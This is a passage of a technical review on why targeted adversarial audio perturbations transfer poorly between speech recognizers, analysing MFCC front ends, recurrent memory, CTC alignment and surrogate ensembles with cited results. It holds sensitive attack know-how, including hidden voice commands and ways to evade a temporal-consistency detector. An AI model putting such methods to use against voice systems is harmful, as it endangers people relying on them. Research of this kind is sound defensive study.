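Length alone does not prevent transfer, because long target sentences transfer between some recognizers. Olivier and colleagues used targets of 7 to 21 words, and word-level success reached 81% on one victim model with self-supervised pretraining.

The multiplication argument allows for such cases, because length lowers the transfer rate only to the extent that single words fail. With q = 0.98, even a 20-word sentence would come out entirely correct about two times in three. With q = 0.81, a ten-word sentence would do so only 12% of the time. Olivier and colleagues don't report exact matches, so it is unclear how many of the sentences behind the 81% were entirely correct.

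The objection does show that length can't fully explain the failures elsewhere. In the four recognizers without self-supervised pretraining, only 6 to 7.5% of the target came through at the word level, so most single words failed too. *DistriBlock* (2023) tried 100 targeted recordings from each of two attacks on several pairs of recognizers, and the WER against the target was always much closer to 100% than to 0%. If words had transferred as well as they did in the nine-word recognizer, the WER would have been nearer 60%. Multiplying a low rate for single words across a sentence can leave practically no transfer of whole sentences, but it doesn't explain why that rate is so low in these recognizers when most of a long sentence gets through in others.

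## Feature extraction before the network

Differences in feature extraction may be one reason most single words fail to transfer between some recognizers. The attacker perturbs the waveform, but in many recognizers the network receives only a summary of it. If the surrogate and the victim summarize sound differently, a perturbation that greatly changes one network's input may barely change the other's.

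### Computing MFCCs

Take one second of speech at 16 kHz. Suppose the front end cuts it into frames of 25 milliseconds (400 samples) and starts a new frame every 10 milliseconds (160 samples), which gives 98 full frames. In *The Faults in our ASRs*, Abdullah and colleagues list the steps that turn each frame into MFCCs. The first is a discrete Fourier transform, which measures how much of each frequency the frame contains. Squaring its magnitude gives the power spectrum:

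Pₖ = | Σₙ sₙ · e^(−2πikn/400) |²

Here sₙ is the n-th sample of the frame, and k indexes 201 frequencies from 0 to 8,000 Hz, spaced 40 Hz apart. Squaring discards the phase, the point in its cycle where each wave starts.

People distinguish low frequencies more finely than high ones, so the front end next converts frequencies to the mel scale:

mel(f) = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700)

The range from 0 to 1,000 Hz covers 1,000 mels, while the range from 4,000 to 8,000 Hz covers only about 700. The front end spaces overlapping triangular filters, say 26, evenly along the mel scale and adds up the power under each, which reduces the 201 numbers to 26 energies.

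The feature extractor then takes the logarithm of each band's energy, because perceived loudness grows roughly logarithmically. This makes quiet bands very sensitive to small changes. If a perturbation adds one unit of energy to a band that holds 10,000 units during a vowel, the natural logarithm rises by 0.0001. If the band holds only one unit during a pause, it rises by 0.69.

Finally, a cosine transform turns the 26 log energies Eₘ into coefficients:

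cⱼ = Σₘ log(Eₘ) · cos(πj(m − ½)/26)

The first few coefficients describe the broad shape of the spectrum, and the later ones describe finer ripples. The front end keeps only the first 13, which reduces the second of speech from 16,000 numbers to 98 × 13 = 1,274.

### Changes that leave the features alone

For a small perturbation δ, the features change by approximately Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the 1,274 features with respect to the 16,000 samples. J has only 1,274 rows, so the waveform can change slightly in at least 14,726 independent directions without changing any feature to first order. On average, at least 92% of the energy of faint random noise falls in these directions, and the rest can still alter the features.

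An attacker who follows the gradient wastes none of the perturbation on directions that leave the features unchanged. The gradient with respect to the waveform is Jᵀu, where J is the Jacobian of the features with respect to the waveform and u is the gradient with respect to the features, so it lies entirely within the 1,274 or fewer directions that change the features. If the victim computes its MFCCs in the same way, its gradient at the same recording lies within those directions too. Two random directions in 1,274 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.028, compared with 0.008 in 16,000 dimensions. A shared MFCC stage should therefore make transfer somewhat easier, though 0.028 is still tiny.

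A log-mel spectrogram is the front end's output before the cosine transform. With 80 filters, it would have 98 × 80 = 7,840 values for the same second. MFCCs are weighted sums of log-mel energies, so any change to the MFCCs must also change the energies from the same filters, but some changes to the energies leave the MFCCs unaltered. A perturbation computed on a log-mel surrogate may therefore lose part of its effect on an MFCC victim, while one computed on an MFCC surrogate should reach a log-mel victim's features in full.

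Learned front ends, such as the convolutional layers of wav2vec 2.0, do not discard information by a fixed rule. They can use phase and fine frequency detail if that lowers the training loss, and separately trained models may learn different features.

### Mismatch and regularization

These differences suggest that perturbations may fail to transfer because the surrogate and the victim extract different features from the same audio (the mismatch hypothesis). Another possibility is that a fixed front end hinders transfer by smoothing what the network behind it learns, even if both models use the same front end (the regularization hypothesis).

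Mismatched features can't explain why transfer between copies of the small recognizer rose from 42% to 60% when trainable layers replaced the MFCCs. The control copies all computed identical MFCCs. If anything, the trainable layers introduced a mismatch, since each copy could learn its own features.

Abdullah and colleagues therefore favor regularization, but the smoothing they describe makes the surrogate harder to fool as well as the victim. In the straight-line approximation, a perturbation that lowers the surrogate's loss by D = e · ‖g‖ lowers the victim's by

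e · ‖h‖ · cos θ = D · (‖h‖ / ‖g‖) · cos θ

The ablation matched perturbations by the surrogate's confidence, not by size, so D was roughly fixed while e varied. If MFCCs halve the sensitivity of both networks, the attacker needs a perturbation twice as large, and its effect on the victim stays the same. Regularization could then reduce transfer only by making the two gradients less aligned, or through curvature the approximation leaves out. For example, MFCCs might remove cues that all five copies would otherwise have learned to use. Abdullah and colleagues did not measure the gradients, so this is a guess.

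Evidence from other tasks is mixed on whether MFCCs hinder transfer in general. The results for sound classifiers in *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* are consistent with this idea. But *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Synthetic Speech Detection* (2022) tested detectors of computer-generated voices and found that, among those with spectrogram-like features, attacks computed on MFCC models transferred best. For the small recognizer, regularization is the better of the two explanations, but mainly because mismatch is impossible there.

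### When the front ends differ

Mismatch could still matter for models that do have different front ends. In *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, a 2019 paper on recognizing everyday sounds, untargeted examples made on log-mel models transferred worst to a model that takes raw audio. The only examples that transferred to that model, a DenseNet, came from another DenseNet, so architecture apparently mattered too.

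However, perturbations often carry over from one front end to another. Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, perturbed spectrograms of music, converted them back into audio and fed the audio to a classifier that works directly on waveforms. The classifier's accuracy fell from 78% to 28%. Part of that drop may come from the conversion, which can damage the sound even without an attack.

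*Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification by Adversarial Examples* (2018) controlled for the effect of conversion by converting clean recordings too. A model that used MFCCs was 81% accurate on the converted clean recordings and 62% accurate on adversarial recordings computed with mel-spectrum features. In the synthetic speech study, changing the feature extraction settings had only a limited effect on transfer. In *Who is Real Bob?*, replacing the MFCCs made no difference.

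None of these systems has to output a sentence, as a speech recognizer does. For speech recognizers, the most useful evidence on front-end mismatch comes from pairs of models that have the same front end. The DeepSpeech copies had the same front end, and only runner-up transcriptions transferred between them.

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, tested a pair of recognizers with even more in common. One was an encoder-decoder with recurrent layers, and the other used only its encoder, with CTC decoding, so the two shared the front end and all the encoder's weights. Targeted perturbations computed on the CTC version succeeded on it for 91% of the clips. On the encoder-decoder, the WER against the target sentence was 86%, a word-level success of only 14%. Untargeted perturbations transferred easily between the two models and produced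 a WER of 121%.

So targeted transfer can fail almost completely without any mismatch in the front end. A mismatch may worsen transfer between other pairs of recognizers, but it can't be the main cause of the failures.

### Perturbing learned speech features

If recognizers with different front ends rely on some of the same speech features, attacks that perturb those features should transfer better. Two research teams tried this approach using WavLM, a model that learned general speech features from unlabelled audio.

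Jin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, computed perturbations on DeepSpeech2 and added a second loss term that rewarded audio whose WavLM features resembled those of a recording of someone saying the target sentence. Although the attack was targeted, they scored transfer as untargeted, counting a success if more than half the characters differed from the original text. Adding the term to Carlini and Wagner's attack raised success on Whisper-large-v3 from 29.5% to 60%. Features from WavLM's lower layers, which are closer to the sound itself, worked better than those from higher layers.

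The SNR was about 9 dB with and without the extra term, so a louder perturbation doesn't explain the improvement. But at 9 dB the perturbation's amplitude is more than a third of the speech's, and the altered audio may have started to sound like the target recording. Counting how often Whisper output words from the target sentence would be more informative than counting its mistakes.

In June 2026, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, went further and stopped adding noise to the waveform altogether. Their attack first converts a recording x into WavLM features E(x). It adds a perturbation δ to the features and passes the result through a vocoder V, a network that turns speech features back into sound:

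x′ = V(E(x) + δ), with ‖δ‖ at most 10% of ‖E(x)‖

The attack adjusts δ over 50 steps to make the surrogate, Whisper-small, less likely to produce the correct transcript. A penalty discourages abrupt changes in the features between frames and audio energy above 6,000 Hz, both of which would make the result sound unnatural. WavLM and the vocoder stay fixed throughout.

Liao and colleagues tested the audio on 999 LibriSpeech clips. The attack is untargeted, so the figures are word error rates against the correct transcript:

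| Recognizer | Front end | WER under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small (surrogate) | log-mel | 75% |
| Whisper-large | log-mel | 53% |
| wav2vec 2.0 with CTC | learned | 42% |
| HuBERT with CTC | learned | 40% |

The attack also transferred to Whisper-tiny, which still had a WER of 65% after one form of adversarial training, in which a model is trained on perturbed recordings. Liao and colleagues report an average WER across the victims 26.6 percentage points higher than with the strongest earlier attack they tried. Success on the surrogate was a poor guide to transfer, since three of the earlier attacks did better than theirs on the undefended surrogate. One of the three, which plays a short noise before the recording, reached 99.5%.

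Most of the mistakes did not come from the vocoder. Without the part of the loss that attacks the recognizer, the WER was 6.6%, close to the 4.75% for the original clips. This control was apparently run only on Whisper-small. People who transcribed the adversarial audio had a WER of 5.5%, and ten volunteers judged 86% of the altered clips indistinguishable from the originals.

These results show that untargeted perturbations can transfer from a recognizer that uses a log-mel spectrogram to recognizers that learn features from the waveform. The lower WERs on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT might reflect a mismatch in features, but those models also differ from Whisper in training and in how they output text. In the other direction, WavLM is closely related to both victims, which may have made them more vulnerable to changes in its features. The study didn't vary the front end alone or test whether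 attacks targeting a chosen sentence transfer.

### Attacks based on signal processing

Some attacks on recognizers don't use gradients. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) altered recordings of spoken commands so that people heard noise but recognizers still output the commands. They did this by changing mainly what the front end discards. One of their methods reverses very short stretches of the waveform, and another randomizes the phase. Both largely preserve the power spectrum. Reversing a stretch of sound, for example, doesn't change how much of each frequency it contains.

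This worked on all ten speech recognizers they tested, including commercial ones whose design they didn't know. However, they generated many versions of each command and, for each recognizer, picked the worst-sounding version that the recognizer still transcribed correctly. The results therefore show that the method works on all ten recognizers, but not that any single audio file does. The front ends may also have been less varied than they appear. The paper lists Mozilla's DeepSpeech as a system that learns its own features, but a later paper from the same group says the version it tested uses MFCCs.

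Hiding a command is much easier than making an ordinary targeted perturbation. The attacker starts with a recording of the command and only has to keep its features roughly the same. If the features don't change, any network behind that front end will give the same output as it did for the original recording, whatever its weights. An ordinary targeted attack has to change the features, and the resulting words depend on the weights.

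The later paper, *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019), instead describes an attack that removes the quietest components of a recording, which listeners hardly notice but recognizers rely on. The front end keeps these components, and its logarithm may even exaggerate their loss, because the log energy of a quiet band drops steeply as the energy approaches zero. The attack is untargeted, and its name comes from a recognizer that transcribed "no evil" as "Kenansville".

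Abdullah and colleagues estimate that 3 to 87% of files transfer between recognizers, depending on the pair. They counted a file as transferable if its distortion was at least the average needed to fool the other recognizer. This mainly measures how much distortion each recognizer tolerates. Fooling Google's recognizer for telephone calls took the most distortion, so 87% of the files made for it counted as transferable to DeepSpeech, compared with 3% in the opposite direction.

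In the paper, altering a single speech sound in a sentence changed DeepSpeech's transcript more than DeepSpeech2's. The similarity between the new and original transcripts, where 1 means the same words, was 0.4 for DeepSpeech, which used MFCCs, and 0.7 for DeepSpeech2, which used spectrograms. The team suggests that the different front ends may be a reason, though the two recognizers also differed in other ways.

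Newer recognizers seem to resist the Kenansville attack fairly well. Olivier and Raj found that it had little effect at SNRs above 20 dB, and that listeners easily noticed the distortion at lower SNRs. *DistriBlock* found it a real threat only at the strongest of three settings.

There is better evidence of transfer for a related attack, Yeehaw Junction, which makes a recognizer output nothing. In *Attacks as Defenses* (2022), 31 to 97% of the files made for one commercial recognizer also worked on another, averaging 74% over the 12 pairs. An empty transcript is technically a single chosen output, but it is probably the easiest one to transfer, since the attacker only has to stop the recognizer from detecting any words.

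Abdullah and colleagues acknowledged in their 2022 ablation study that no signal-processing attack had yet produced clean-sounding audio that a recognizer transcribes as a sentence of the attacker's choice. These attacks either sounded like noise or caused arbitrary mistakes. Similar front ends help an attacker preserve a command or spoil a transcript on several recognizers, but the attacker must also control what the network does with the features to replace one sentence with another.

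## Recurrent memory and CTC alignment

In a recurrent network, a small change to the sound affects every later time step, and small differences between two networks' weights could make those effects diverge more with each step. CTC training may add to the divergence because it doesn't specify when a network should output each letter, so two networks can learn different timings. Two recognizers could therefore transcribe ordinary speech equally well but respond differently to the same perturbation.

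### Passing a change from step to step

A recurrent layer has a state, a list of numbers that it recomputes at every time step from the previous state and the new features. Write hₜ for the state at step t and xₜ for the features at that step. A slight change to the features at step s changes the state at a later step t in proportion to

∂hₜ/∂xₛ = (∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁) · (∂hₜ₋₁/∂hₜ₋₂) · … · (∂hₛ₊₁/∂hₛ) · (∂hₛ/∂xₛ)

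The product has one factor for each step the change passes through, or nearly 50 over one second of audio in DeepSpeech.

In the simplest case, the state is a single number and the rule is

h(t) = a · h(t−1) + x(t)

Every factor then equals a, and an input's effect after 20 steps (0.4 seconds) is a²⁰. That is 0.36 if a = 0.95 and 0.12 if a = 0.90. A difference of about 5% in one weight therefore produces a threefold difference in the response after 20 steps and a fifteenfold difference after 50.

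This toy network shows that similar models can respond differently, but it doesn't yet give a reason for transfer to fail. Both versions respond in the same direction, only by different amounts. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the final state of a long recording. Going back in time from the end, the gradient is 1, a, a², a³ and so on. For two networks with weights a and b, the cosine between their gradients is

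cos θ = √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) / (1 − ab)

which is 0.94 for 0.95 and 0.90. In the straight-line approximation of Demontis and colleagues, a perturbation would transfer between these two networks almost perfectly.

A state with many numbers behaves differently, because the factors are then matrices, which can rotate a change as well as shrink it. Suppose the state has two numbers, and each step rotates a change to it by 10 degrees in the surrogate and 13 degrees in the victim. After 30 steps, the same change to the sound moves the two states at right angles to each other. After 60 steps, it moves them in opposite directions, so a change that helps the attack on the surrogate hinders the attack on the victim. Real recurrent layers have hundreds or thousands of numbers in their state, and the transfer studies on DeepSpeech do not measure how quickly the directions diverge.

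The DeepSpeech models in those studies had long short-term memory (LSTM) layers, as Olivier and colleagues note. An LSTM uses the current input and its own previous output to set how much of its state it keeps at each step. In the toy example, *a* would vary from step to step, and the perturbation could change it. The product of derivatives is therefore accurate only for very small changes, and a long attack may make larger ones.

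Abdullah and colleagues suspected that recurrence reduces transfer, partly because the recurrent layer was the only layer in a typical speech network without a counterpart in an image classifier. They also expected LSTMs to reduce transfer more than the simple recurrent layer in their nine-word recognizer, because LSTMs have more weights, but they did not test this.

### Transcribing half of an adversarial clip

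Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, studied how a perturbation's effect depends on the rest of the recording in order to detect adversarial audio. They transcribe the first half of a clip on its own, then transcribe the whole clip and compare the first transcript with the same length of text from the start of the second. If the clip is ordinary speech, the two texts should be nearly the same.

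The experiments used DeepSpeech and Carlini and Wagner's attack. DeepSpeech transcribed one clean clip as "then good bye said the rats and they went home" and its first half alone as "then good bye said the raps", which nearly matches the start of the full transcription. The transcriptions of adversarial clips changed much more when the clips were cut in half. One went from "this is an adversarial example" to "thes on adequate", and another went from "hey google please cancel my medical appointment" to "he goes cancer".

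Yang and colleagues measure how well the test separates adversarial clips from clean ones using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial clip is less consistent than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When consistency was measured by the WER between the two texts, the AUC was 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on LibriSpeech. Keeping four fifths of the clip and counting characters instead of words raised the AUC to 0.969.

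In the experiment most relevant to transfer, the researchers tried to evade their own test by attacking the two halves of a clip separately and then joining them. In one case, the first half alone produced "this is an" and the second half alone produced "adversarial example". The joined clip produced "this is a quantity of people and set to work in a lift", which is close to what the speaker had said from "a quantity" onwards. Joining clean halves had a negligible effect.

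The perturbation in the second half and the network's weights were the same in both cases. The main difference was the network's state when it reached that half. This is what one would expect if a perturbation works only in combination with particular states. A second network with different weights is in a different state at every moment, even when it receives the same audio.

That is an inference the study didn't test. Yang and colleagues tried each clip only on the recognizer it was made for. Their DeepSpeech model also processes the recording in both directions, so the second half can affect the first words, and it uses a beam search, so a few changed letters can lead to different words. A recognizer without recurrence might produce equally inconsistent halves, but the study didn't test one.

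Adversarial clips are also fragile for reasons that have little to do with memory. When Yang and colleagues rounded every sample of the adversarial LibriSpeech clips to a multiple of 256, DeepSpeech's WER against the correct transcript fell from 103% to 29%, although rounding doesn't change the order or timing of the sounds. An attacker who allowed for the rounding succeeded at least 98% of the time.

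Allowing for the cut was harder but possible. The team also computed perturbations that had to work on both the whole clip and its first half. If the detector cut the clip where the attacker expected, the AUC fell to 0.61 when they counted words and 0.52 when they counted characters, which is close to guessing. When the attacker and the detector both chose cutting points at random, it stayed at about 0.87. So a recurrent network does not make consistent halves impossible, and at least part of the inconsistency arises because an ordinary attack isn't optimized for them.

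### Recognizers without recurrence

If recurrence were the main reason for failed transfer, targeted perturbations should transfer between recognizers without it. In the small nine-word recognizer, 88% transferred after Abdullah and colleagues replaced its recurrent layer, but none did in the full-size wav2letter, which also has no recurrence.

Recurrent memory also doesn't explain poor transfer between Transformers, which have no recurrence. Olivier and colleagues trained two wav2vec 2.0 networks without pretraining, one with 12 Transformer layers and one with 24. Character-level targeted success between them was 19% in one direction and 23% in the other. Two unrelated sentences would score 15 to 20%, so almost nothing transferred.

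Olivier and Raj tested pairs of recognizers in which only one was recurrent. Perturbations computed on a Transformer trained with CTC gave a WER of 96% against the target sentence on a recurrent encoder-decoder. Those computed on a recurrent CTC model gave 108% on a Transformer encoder-decoder. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) likewise reports limited transfer between DeepSpeech and a Transformer encoder-decoder.

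With access to the models' weights, Carlini and Wagner's attack made both of Olivier and Raj's Transformers output the target sentence every time, at an SNR of 37 to 40 dB. On the two recurrent models, it succeeded for 66% and 91% of the clips, and the perturbations were much louder, with SNRs of 14 and 23 dB. Recurrence seems to make this attack harder to compute. But the Transformers were harder to attack with untargeted projected gradient descent, so which architecture is more resistant depends on the method.

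The argument about products of derivatives may be right without being specific to recurrence. Any deep network multiplies one derivative per layer, and small rotations in each of 24 layers could also leave two networks' gradients pointing in different directions. A recurrent layer is the extreme case. This would explain why removing the recurrent layer helped so much in a network with only a few layers, and why perturbations transfer no better between large recognizers that never had one.

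### Fifteen ways to write "at"

DeepSpeech, wav2vec 2.0 and the small recognizer's usual pipeline all output symbols frame by frame, so the choice of frames is another place where two models can differ. An alignment π assigns one character or blank to each frame, and collapses to a text by the usual rule (merge repeats, then delete blanks). CTC gives a text y the probability

P(y | x) = Σ ∏ₜ pₜ(πₜ)

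where pₜ(πₜ) is the probability that the network gives to the alignment's symbol at frame t. The product runs over the frames, and the sum runs over every alignment that collapses to y.

For the word "at" in four frames, there are 15 such alignments. With a dash for a blank, they are:

| Number of blanks | Alignments |
|---|---|
| None | aaat, aatt, attt |
| One | –aat, –att, aa–t, a–tt, aat–, att– |
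| Two | ––at, –a–t, –at–, a––t, a–t–, at–– |

The number grows very quickly. A text of U characters, r of which repeat the character before them, has

C(T + U − r, 2U)

alignments over T frames, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For "open the door" in one second of DeepSpeech output (13 characters, one repeat, 50 frames), this comes to about 2 × 10¹⁷.

CTC training counts every alignment that produces the right transcript as correct. If one network learns to output the "d" of "door" a frame later than another does, its loss isn't necessarily higher. CTC networks also tend to be "peaky", which means they output blanks most of the time and give each character a brief, confident peak. *Hear No Evil* (Das and Chau, 2022) describes this behaviour as well studied and suggests that it makes a CTC output easy to attack. Two separately trained networks could therefore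 put their confident peaks for the same character on slightly different frames.

### Peaks that arrive one frame late

Such a difference could stop a perturbation from transferring. In a simple example, a speaker says "it" and the attacker wants the transcript "at". The recording has four frames, and the only possible symbols are a, i, t and the blank. In every frame, each network gives one symbol a probability of 94% and the other three 2% each. The victim's peaks come one frame after the surrogate's. The perturbation affects only the first frame, where it makes "a" the most probable symbol on both networks.

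| Frame | Surrogate before | Surrogate after | Victim before | Victim after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i | a | blank | a |
| 2 | blank | blank | i | i |
| 3 | t | t | blank | blank |
| 4 | blank | blank | t | t |

Summed over all 15 alignments, the surrogate's probability for "at" rises from 1.8% to 83%. The victim's rises only from 1.8% to 3.5%, and its most likely output is now "ait", at 82%. The perturbation replaced the "i" with "a" on the surrogate, but on the victim it added an "a" in a previously empty frame and left the "i" in place. At 50 steps a second, one frame lasts only 20 milliseconds.

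CTC lets the attack use any alignment that produces the target, but the attack will tend to strengthen the one that is already most probable, because the gradient of log P(y | x) weights each alignment by its share of P(y | x). After the attack in this example, a–t– supplies 94% of the surrogate's probability for "at", so nearly all further changes would strengthen that alignment.

Having many valid alignments can also help a perturbation transfer. Suppose instead that the recording is silent and the perturbation creates both letters. The surrogate outputs a–t– and the victim, responding one frame later, outputs –a–t. Both outputs collapse to "at", which each network gives a probability of 83%. If the victim had to reproduce the surrogate's exact alignment, it would give "at" a probability of 0.02⁴, or about one in six million.

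A delay is harmless if it shifts every letter of the new text equally and there is no old text to remove. But an attack on a spoken sentence also has to remove the old letters. The delay may also vary from letter to letter, in which case two letters can land on the same frame or change places. How much this matters for real recognizers depends on how far apart their peaks usually are, which Abdullah and colleagues don't report for any of the copies in their ablation study. This would be useful to measure, because pairs of copies with closely matched peaks should share more perturbations if timing is important.

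### The timing of "weather"

Chen and colleagues computed adversarial perturbations on DeepSpeech that hid short commands, such as "how is the weather", in clips of songs. They compared DeepSpeech's alignments for the word "weather" in six of these clips with its alignments for two synthetic voices that pronounced the word normally. In this version of their table, a dash stands for one or more blanks, and the last column gives the number of frames that hold a letter.

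| Audio | Alignment | Frames with a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic female voice | wweeaa–tthherrr– | 14 |
| Synthetic male voice | wweea–ttherr | 11 |
| Adversarial, one-second clip | wwea–t–h–err | 9 |
| Adversarial, one-second clip | weea–tthherr | 11 |
| Adversarial, two-second clip | w–ea–tttheerr– | 11 |
| Adversarial, two-second clip | wweaa–tthherr– | 12 |
| Adversarial, four-second clip | ww–eath–err | 9 |
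| Adversarial, four-second clip | w–eattheerr | 10 |

Chen and colleagues judge that the alignments from the one- and two-second clips resemble the synthetic voices more than those from the four-second clips do. They suggest that unnatural timing hurts transfer. For instance, DeepSpeech will decode "w–ea–ther" as "weather", although nobody can pronounce the word that fast. They put its length at about 120 milliseconds, but nine frames of 20 milliseconds would make 180, which is still very short. Such a compressed word has features quite unlike those of normal speech, and a recognizer that aligns letters with frames differently may not transcribe it correctly.

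This is plausible, and it goes further than the one-frame example above. A perturbation that resembles a normally timed word contains something that any good recognizer has learned to detect, but this is missing if the perturbation instead exploits timing that only DeepSpeech tolerates.

The table is weak evidence for it, though. The two synthetic voices differ by three frames, more than the male voice differs from any of the adversarial clips. One of the one-second clips has as few letter frames as the shorter four-second clip. With only two clips of each length and a single word, the pattern could easily be chance.

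Chen and colleagues also didn't vary timing alone. They give transfer rates only for two-second clips, and using a longer clip would change more than the timing of the letters. A direct test would keep the song, clip length and loudness fixed and replace the CTC sum with a loss for one chosen alignment. The attacker could then use natural timing in some files and compressed timing in others, and compare how many of each the victim model transcribes as the target.

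### Attention, transducers and CTC

If CTC's freedom over timing were a major obstacle to transfer, recognizers with another output mechanism might behave differently. An encoder-decoder uses a set of weights, called attention, to determine which parts of the recording the decoder draws on for each new token, and it doesn't output a symbol for each frame. A transducer is a compromise between the two. It moves through the frames in order and can output blanks, as CTC does, but each prediction also depends on the text it has already written.

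Lu and colleagues, whose universal noises appeared earlier in connection with the length of the target, compared all three mechanisms. Their recognizers had the same kind of encoder, a Conformer with 16 layers, and between 8.9 and 10.4 million weights. The target was "thank you", and they either added the noise, the same four seconds for every recording, to the beginning of the speech or played it before the speech began. The figures are success rates on the two LibriSpeech test sets:

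| Output mechanism | Noise added to the speech | Noise before the speech |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 98.7% and 99.5% | 99.9% and 99.9% |
| Transducer | 1.9% and 2.8% | 36% and 38% |
| CTC | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0.07% |

The attack failed almost completely against CTC, even though Lu and colleagues allowed the noise to be as loud as the audio format permits. They attribute the difference to the attention decoder, which can ignore most of the recording. It concentrated on the first few seconds, where the noise was, wrote "thank you" and stopped. CTC and transducers have to account for every frame, so a four-second noise has little effect on the clean speech that follows it. Playing the noise first worked better against the transducer, perhaps because it left the decoder in a bad state before the speech started.

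Although CTC was the hardest of the three mechanisms to steer towards a fixed text, it was the easiest to disrupt. When Lu and colleagues computed a universal noise that only had to cause mistakes, the WER on the cleaner test set was 106% for CTC, 88% for the transducer and 76% for attention.

A newer comparison reverses the ranking for targeted attacks. Das and Chau started from a public recognizer that had both a CTC output and an attention decoder on top of one Conformer encoder. They trained it further with different mixtures of the two losses:

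L = λ · L(CTC) + (1 − λ) · L(attention)

They then attacked about a thousand Common Voice clips with projected gradient descent, computing a separate perturbation for each clip. After 500 steps, the WER against the target was 38% for the model trained and run with CTC only and 93% for the attention-only model. After 2,000 steps, it was 7% and 50%. Using both outputs together gave a WER between 19% and 37% after 2,000 steps, so adding CTC made the recognizer easier to control than it was with attention alone.

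Olivier and Raj's results are consistent with this. Their attacks on encoder-decoders needed louder perturbations than attacks on the encoders alone with CTC decoding, and succeeded less often when the models were recurrent. They think the extra depth of an encoder-decoder may simply make its gradients harder to follow.

The contradiction with Lu and colleagues probably comes from the type of attack. A universal noise has to work on recordings the attacker has never heard, and it covers only the first four seconds. That works well against an attention decoder if the noise can draw its attention away from the rest of the recording. A perturbation computed for one known clip can change every frame, and a CTC network makes this fairly easy because the probabilities for each frame don't depend on the letters it has already output. Das and Chau's use of lorem ipsum, a Latin-like filler text, as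 the target may have widened the gap too, because an attention decoder trained on English word sequences should be especially unlikely to output it.

None of these results measure transfer, because each attack used the weights of the recognizer it was tested on. The best evidence on whether the output mechanism affects transfer comes from two recurrent models in Olivier and Raj's work. The models had identical encoder weights, but hardly any targeted perturbations worked on both. Since both models decoded the same encoder outputs, the failure must have arisen after the encoder. A perturbation can evidently change the encoder's output so that CTC decodes it as the target sentence but an attention decoder doesn't.

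A mismatch in output mechanism can therefore be enough to stop a targeted perturbation, but transfer can also fail without one. The DeepSpeech copies all used CTC and still failed to share perturbations. Olivier and colleagues tested four victims without self-supervised pretraining. One of them, M-CTC, uses CTC like the surrogates, but targeted perturbations worked hardly better on it than on the other three. CTC doesn't prevent transfer either, since whole sentences transfer well between CTC recognizers that share self-supervised pretraining.

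### Changing only the loss

Most of these comparisons change the network along with the loss. Lu and colleagues gave their CTC model a simple output layer and the other two models a recurrent decoder, so the differences could come from the decoder as easily as from the loss. Olivier and Raj's two models also had different decoders.

Das and Chau did run one comparison in which only the training loss varied. They trained models with the CTC loss weight λ set to 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, then discarded the CTC output and used only the attention decoder for both transcription and the attack, so the attacked networks all had the same design. After 2,000 attack steps, the WER against the target was 50% for the model trained without CTC loss and 60 to 63% for the other three. Training with CTC seems to have made the shared encoder somewhat harder to attack. But all four models came from a recognizer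 already trained with CTC, which may have reduced the difference between them. Das and Chau also did not test any perturbation on a second model.

None of these studies has changed only the loss and measured transfer, though this should be possible without changing the network. One could train several copies of a recognizer with CTC and several more with a fixed label for every frame, taken from a single alignment of each transcript. The second group would learn to place each letter at the same moment. If targeted perturbations transferred much more often within that group than among the CTC copies, CTC's freedom over timing would be part of the reason transfer fails.

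## Perturbations fitted too closely to one model

Failed transfer may be partly due to the attack. A perturbation computed on one network only has to work on that network, so the optimizer can exploit anything that lowers the loss there, including quirks that no other network shares. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened in the DeepSpeech experiments. They think the perturbations contained only weak features of the target phrases, and they reject Abdullah and colleagues' view that an inherent property of speech recognizers prevents transfer.

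### Just past the boundary

Carlini and Wagner's attack repeatedly reduces the noise, so it tends to end just past the surrogate's decision boundary, which may not be far enough to cross the victim's. A larger margin can fix this. Suppose that, in some direction, the surrogate's output switches to the target when the perturbation reaches a length of 10, and the victim's switches at 12. A perturbation of length 10.5 works only on the surrogate, but one of length 13 works on both. Abdullah and colleagues use this to explain why 40% of their high-confidence files aimed at the runner-up transcription transferred, but only 6.5% of the low-confidence ones did. Olivier and colleagues report that keeping the limit on each sample fixed greatly improves transfer.

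A margin on the surrogate is not always enough for transfer, though. Abdullah and colleagues' projected gradient descent attack also kept the limit fixed, and every file had a confidence above 0.9, but none transferred. An optimizer can raise the surrogate's confidence by using features that the victim shares or quirks that it doesn't share, and only the shared features affect the victim. In the nine-word recognizer without MFCCs, running the attack for longer was associated with slightly worse transfer.

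### Averaging out the quirks

A simple model shows why using several surrogates should help, but only up to a limit. Suppose each recognizer's gradient is the sum of a part shared by all recognizers and an individual part. Suppose also that the individual parts have equal length and are orthogonal to the shared part and to each other. If ρ is the fraction of a gradient's squared length that comes from the shared part, then the cosine between one surrogate's gradient and the victim's is ρ.

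If the attacker averages the gradients of K surrogates, the shared part stays the same. The private parts partly cancel, and their squared length falls to 1/K of what it was. The cosine with the victim's gradient becomes

cos θ = ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

The figures in this table are arithmetic, not measurements:

| Shared fraction (ρ) | 1 surrogate | 4 surrogates | 100 surrogates | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
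| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

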